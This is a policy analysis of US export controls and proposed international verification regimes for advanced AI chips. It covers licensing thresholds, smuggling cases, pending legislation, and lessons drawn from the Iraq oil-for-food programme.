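The United States controls most exports of advanced AI chips, because American companies design the leading ones and US law still applies to the chips abroad. As of December 2026, a seller needs a US licence to send them to China, to several other countries, or to any data centre that rents out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. There is no international agreement on AI chips, but researchers have drafted proposals under which an international body would track chips and approve transfers, and inspectors would check how the owners used them.

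### Why governments control chips

Developers train leading AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this processing power, or compute, is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide. Officials can count chips, sellers can withhold them, and only a few companies make them, whereas anyone who has a finished model can copy its file.

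The same chip can analyse medical scans or help design a weapon, so a licence has to cover more than the hardware. An exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's licensing agency, which chips it wants to sell, how many, who will receive them, where they will be and what they will be used for.

### Which chips China can buy

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licenses to export high-performance AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which they exchange data with memory, under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

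TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so they give the same TPP. The table applies the formula to manufacturers' published speeds. Its last column shows how many chips add up to 12 million TPP, the threshold in a newer rule on data centres.

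| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial | about 330 |

The MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP limit. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and it applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses for shipments to China from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

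### The conditions on approved sales

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to make nine certifications. One of them limits volume. For each chip model, the total processing performance sent to China may be no more than half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the model's launch. If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, China could receive up to 200,000. The limit rises with American sales, so it does not cap China's total computing power. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

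Before export, an independent US-headquartered laboratory has to test at least a sample of the chips from every shipment in the United States. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. Its test can catch a seller who understates a chip's performance, but can't show where the chip goes next.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and explain how the buyer will screen them. If a model is trained on the chips, the buyer may not share its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

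BIS depends heavily on what the exporter and the buyer tell it, though it says it will routinely check the certifications. It expected the change to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate looks far too low for nine certifications with supporting data.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The BIS rule contains no such fee, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share as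 an import tariff.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia by renting time on it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of this gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked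 to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS does not consider the same security threat. An operator might find it hard to prove that a customer uses rented chips only for recommendations.

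Sellers now also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS had already restricted sales to Chinese companies abroad, and in guidance dated 31 May it reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates (BIS, 2026).

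The exemption for American buyers is simpler than earlier plans for trusted buyers. It depends mainly on a buyer's nationality, while the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration issued in January 2025, relied more on how well a buyer protected its chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Diffusion Rule was meant to give countries and companies access to large clusters of chips if they accepted safety and security measures. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule removed most of it.

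### Smuggling and the agency's capacity

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. Court cases give firmer details about particular networks.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips assuming a price of $30,000 each. They falsified shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. Prosecutors said others involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

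In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, charging three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, but not the company. They allege that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants set up dummy servers to show inspectors. If so, an inspector who only counted machines would have found nothing wrong.

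The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to send abroad. Grunewald and Fist reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In China, American officials can visit a buyer only with the Chinese government's agreement. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications of all kinds were waiting, and an official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. In the 2023 financial year, BIS took 38 days on average to process an application. The November rule will add to this work, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

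### What Congress may change

Three export-control bills may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add them in July. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

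On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the final bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, but it could change that policy without asking Congress, as it did for the H200. A second bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

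The third, the Chip Security Act, covers chips after they are exported. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether the chips have been diverted. The department could choose among methods such as inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. The method also fails if smugglers can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

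The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing.

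The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the alleged dummy servers support the point.

### What draft agreements would permit

American export controls try to keep the best chips from China without its consent. The most detailed draft of an international agreement would instead bind a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if built with current methods.

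The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²² for monitoring. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility. That limit is about 253,000 TPP, roughly 1/47 of the threshold in the November rule. A data centre just below the November threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. BIS set its threshold to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of compute, while the draft is meant to stop every country from training more powerful models.

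A new Coalition Technical Body would authorise transfers of chips and track each chip from the factory to a declared facility. It would presume approval for transfers between members and denial for transfers to countries outside the agreement. An American sale to a declared Chinese data centre would therefore normally go ahead, even if BIS now applies a presumption of denial to that chip. The body would be more cautious about chipmaking equipment, because a country that could make its own chips could leave the agreement more easily.

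Inspectors from the same body would visit the declared facilities and check how the chips were used. Owners could still run existing AI models, and people could keep ordinary computers and small groups of chips. These freedoms would make inspection harder, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a forbidden one.

The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the agreement could become less effective if developers find ways to make dangerous models with less compute. The body might then have to lower its limits and monitor more chips, including many that people use for harmless purposes.

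*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways countries could check compliance without revealing commercial or military secrets. One relies on security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still expose a violation, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. The paper leaves governments to decide what the rules should allow.

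*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into the chip. A tamper-resistant device would check each task against agreed rules and block only those the rules forbid. Governments could update the rules jointly with cryptographic signatures, so no country could change them alone. A country might then export chips with less fear of how a buyer would use them. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had opened the devices and that chips already in use, which lack them, were not running forbidden tasks.

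## Which lessons from Iraq apply to permitted exports of AI chips?

Two lessons apply most directly. Inspectors have to keep checking chips after delivery, and governments have to watch the trade that bypasses the licensing system. The lessons about deadlines, lists and expert staff are also useful, with some changes. Iraq is a poor guide to whether a great power would accept such controls, because it had lost a war and the UN held its oil money.

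*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) both use Iraq as a precedent, but they discuss weapons inspections, not the review of import contracts. The comparisons below between the 661 Committee and chip licensing, and the calculations about chips, are therefore this report's own inferences unless attributed to a named work.

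### When nobody answers

Until 2002, a committee member that had put a contract on hold could block it indefinitely by doing nothing, and almost $2 billion of contracts were blocked this way in March 2002. The Security Council then made silence count as approval after ten working days.

An American exporter can't ship AI chips to China until BIS grants a licence, however long that takes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would presume approval for transfers between members. It would also need a deadline, because a presumption of approval doesn't make reviewers reach a decision.

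The case for a deadline therefore holds, but automatic approval is riskier for chips than it was for water pumps, because a buyer could do lasting harm quickly. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H200s could complete 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for a training run, in about three days. The operator could then copy the finished model, and taking back the chips would not remove the copies. A safer rule might approve small orders automatically and send overdue large ones to senior officials, who would have to decide and give reasons.

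### A list that ages

Iraq's green list of permitted goods mostly exempted food, which had seldom caused arguments. The Goods Review List let far more goods through, because anything not on it was allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar choice for chips, in which countries could agree on common export rules that allow or forbid sales by default, depending on the risk.

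A review list should work better for chips than it did for Iraq's imports. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and they are easier to sort. The Goods Review List ran to about 300 pages, while BIS needs just two numbers to sort chips for China, processing performance and memory bandwidth.

The numbers go out of date, however. The Iraqi list required review of computers above 28,000 Mtops, or 28 billion 64-bit operations a second. A single H200 exceeds that more than a thousand times over. A good laptop also exceeds it many times over, so the committee would have to review ordinary office computers if the list were still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security also tied its January 2026 rule to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a weaker model launched later may not qualify for case-by-case review.

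A fixed limit on AI training, by contrast, lets through more capable models over time, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. An international body would probably have to raise some thresholds and lower others, and under a consensus rule one member could block either change. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that thresholds for checking heavy users of compute should be reassessed periodically or tied to a known quantity, such as the compute produced each year. A threshold tied to production would adjust without a vote.

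Control lists also tend to grow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. It argues that such controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect. The Security Council likewise tightened the Goods Review List less than eight months after adopting it, and lost Russia's and Syria's votes. An expiry date on each entry would help, since members would have to agree to keep a restriction rather than to remove it. The sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to end them.

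### Looking for weapons and missing the money

American and British reviewers looked mainly for military uses and almost never put a contract on hold because of its price, although Iraq was hiding kickbacks in inflated prices. Chip reviewers could make the same mistake. Under the January rule, a laboratory tests a sample of chips to confirm their performance. The test doesn't cover price, and a small reseller's willingness to pay far above the market price may be the best sign that it has a forbidden customer.

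Commercial records can reveal what a technical test misses. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, drew on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The contracts indicate that universities and research institutions are a key channel through which China obtains restricted AI hardware.

OIP's customs experts examined prices, and some of them documented the kickbacks, but Benon Sevan kept their evidence from the committee. Adding a price check to chip licensing would therefore not be enough. Whoever checks a chip order's price and ownership should report directly to the people who decide on the licence.

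Reviewers who focus on large amounts of compute could also overlook dangerous uses of smaller amounts. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount. A licence system designed to stop giant training runs would do little to prevent these uses.

### Who has the experts

The United States and Britain did most of the reviewing for the 661 Committee. Other members relied on their reviews but did not trust their motives. When UN weapons experts took over the first review in 2002, they found that most of the old contracts they settled contained no listed goods, and Kofi Annan reported that decisions had become more consistent. This supports giving a chip agreement its own technical staff. American officials now judge chip exports for much of the world, and China would be unlikely to accept their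 decisions about what it may buy.

But disagreements between member countries can also leave a shared staff short-handed. Because the United States and China could not agree on new oil overseers, one overseer did the job alone for more than a year. The same two countries would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose. The coalition would need a rule for breaking such a deadlock. For example, the head of the agency could appoint staff if members miss a deadline, much as the Security Council eventually let the Secretary-General choose the overseers.

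Countries could avoid a joint staff, as they do in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group founded in 1996 to coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), its members set control lists by consensus and exchange information about some of the licences they refuse, but the group has no inspectors and each country applies the lists in its own way. Such a system might suit governments that already trust one another, but it would give the United States and China very little reason to believe each other's promises.

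Companies might resist international experts too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Chip designers and AI developers have similar reasons to object.

### After the goods arrive

In Iraq, inspectors confirmed at the border that goods had arrived, but for almost four years no UN weapons inspector could check what happened to them next. Checks after delivery matter even more for chips, because the owner can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work without moving it, whereas a lorry has to change hands before the army can use it.

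The November 2026 rule therefore covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. But the licence requirement depends on what the person making a transfer knows, so somebody still has to find out how the owner is using the chips.

UNSCOM had a better method before it left Iraq, using remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was running prohibited tests. Avellar and Grunewald cite these cameras as a precedent for remote inspections of data centres, but warn that an operator could use AI to fake the video. They also propose asking owners to send particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They rate both this and location checks by signal delay as highly effective, though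 they base the ratings on their own judgement rather than tests. Signal delay works only after the owner has installed and connected the chips, so it can't detect theft in transit.

Checks on declared chips also miss undeclared ones. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. After this came out, Baker writes, governments pushed the agency to search for hidden sites too, and dozens of countries agreed to give it stronger powers. Scher and colleagues want nearly all AI chips moved into declared, monitored facilities. They expect this to be easy to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Smaller hidden clusters would be harder to find.

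### Trade outside the channel

The Volcker inquiry estimated that Iraq smuggled $10.99 billion of oil outside the programme and took $1.8 billion in illicit income within it, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, a UN information service. Some governments chose to overlook the smuggling. The United States, for example, largely tolerated Iraq's oil sales to Jordan and Turkey because both were friendly states that depended on the sales.

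The US government now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could restrict those countries' exports to the United States, require new licences or blacklist companies. It is unclear whether it would do so to an ally. Under the rule, the government already trusts American companies in the five countries it considers risky, provided that exporters file monthly reports. The Super Micro case gives some reason for caution about this, since prosecutors accuse a founder of that American company of helping to smuggle servers to China.

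Iran is a closer precedent than Iraq because it agreed to the controls on its purchases. The 2015 nuclear deal created a procurement channel through which Iran could buy sensitive goods for its permitted nuclear programme or for civilian industry. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, the channel was meant to prevent secret Iranian purchases or help expose them, and to give confidence that Iran was not stockpiling goods to expand its nuclear programme rapidly if the deal collapsed.

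Some goods that needed approval reportedly bypassed Iran's procurement channel. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel* describes a vicious circle in which foreign banks and suppliers were reluctant to deal with Iranian companies, so the companies kept their old smuggling networks, which made the banks and suppliers still more reluctant. A chip agreement could have the same problem if lawful orders took many months, because buyers would then have a reason to keep using smugglers.

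The Washington Institute also complained that if anyone discovered an illicit purchase, the supplier, not the Iranian buyer, had to explain it. A chip agreement should make the buyer answer for missing chips, since the buyer controls them after delivery.

### A licensed shipment of 10,000 chips

Suppose an international body approves the sale of 10,000 H200 chips, for $300 million ($30,000 each), to a declared data centre in a member country. The licence lets the operator run existing AI models for customers but forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how problems like Iraq's could recur.

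| Stage | In Iraq | With the chips | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Suppliers hid kickbacks in prices | The buyer pays $330 million, which covers a bribe or 1,000 undeclared chips | Invoice, bank transfers, prices of similar sales |
| Decision | Members held contracts without a deadline | A member delays the order to protect its own companies | Dated log of questions, answers and reasons |
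| Delivery | Inspectors ignored cargo from outside the programme | The extra 1,000 chips arrive separately | Factory output, customs papers, chip registry |
| Storage | No weapons inspectors were in the country | The operator sells 1,000 chips and installs dummies | Serial numbers, tests of randomly chosen chips |
| Use | Civilian ministries bought lorries for the army | The operator rents chips to a customer who trains a forbidden model | Job logs, bills, electricity use |
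| Outside trade | Front companies smuggled missile engines | Smuggled chips go to a hidden site | Total production against total registered chips, intelligence |

Auditors would need more than one record, because whoever keeps a record might falsify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry of advanced chips, with surprise audits that compare its entries with factory logs, shipping documents and data from large users. An operator who wanted to hide 1,000 chips would then need help from the factory or the shipper, or would have to deceive them.

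Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were missing, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 100 were missing, a sample of that size would include one about 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance.

The smallest theft that inspectors need to catch depends on what the thief could do with the chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 stolen H200s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, while 100 would need almost ten months. Asking for 30 chips a year would be a modest burden. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of one fleet of Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year, which would be 45 chips in a data centre with 10,000.

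The inspectors would have to check that the chips worked, not just read their labels. In the Super Micro case, according to the indictment, the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

An auditor could look for forbidden training by estimating each customer's compute, multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of chips rented, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. A customer who rented half the data centre would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days. That would justify further questions but not prove a violation, because running a popular existing model could use just as much compute. A customer could also split the work among several providers, none of which would see the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud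 providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### A defeated state and a great power

Iraq could not leave the sanctions regime, because the Security Council had imposed it and suppliers could be paid from Iraq's oil money only through the UN. A great power would join a chip agreement voluntarily, pay for its chips with its own money and be free to leave. Iraq also had no seat on the 661 Committee while the programme was running. China and the United States would presumably both sit on the body that judged their compliance, and if it decided by consensus, either could block action against itself. In this respect, a consensus rule would probably be more dangerous in a chip agreement than it was in the Iraq programme.

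Great powers have also resisted the kind of inspections that Iraq had to accept. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. A study cited by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see the same purpose in an agreement that froze the American lead in chips.

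Without an escrow account, the main penalty for cheating would be the loss of future chips. That threat could be strong while only a few companies make the best chips, but it would weaken as a country built its own industry or a large stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Iraq could run out of spare parts within months of a refusal, but a data centre could keep running for years on the chips it already had.

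Other differences make the task easier. More than 3,600 companies sold goods to the Iraqi government under the programme, so nobody could have known how many pumps or lorries the world might sell to Iraq. Officials can ask a handful of chipmakers for their production figures and look for chips that nobody has registered. Mistaken refusals would also usually do less harm. A hold on a generator could leave an Iraqi hospital without power, while a hold on a chip order would mostly delay a company's work and lose it money, though some chips are used in medicine and research. Reviewers could therefore reasonably be somewhat more cautious with a large chip order than the 661 Committee should have been with water pumps.

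However, chips are harder to find once they disappear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border officials can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no such way to detect a chip. A foreign customer can also rent computing power without any shipment for customs officers to inspect. Iraq's trade included nothing like these rentals, so the Iraqi record offers no tested method for controlling them.

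### Can such analogies be trusted?

Many researchers doubt that older arms control offers many lessons for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collected the usual objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. Governments also disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious.

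Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different, because it can show what failed and why, and a difference between the two cases may explain why a policy would not transfer. This defence suits Iraq well, because many of the failures there had little to do with the technology of pumps or lorries. Reviewers had no deadline, buyers chose their own suppliers, and governments protected their companies and friends. People who license chips could face all of these problems.

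She also passes on a warning that there are few historical cases and no way to rerun them. This applies especially to the Iraqi reforms of 2002, which the Security Council adopted only ten months before the war began. Most of the evidence for deadlines and review lists comes from that short period, while the evidence that goods bypass an approved channel is much broader. It happened in Iraq and reportedly in Iran, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the current controls on China are similarly porous.
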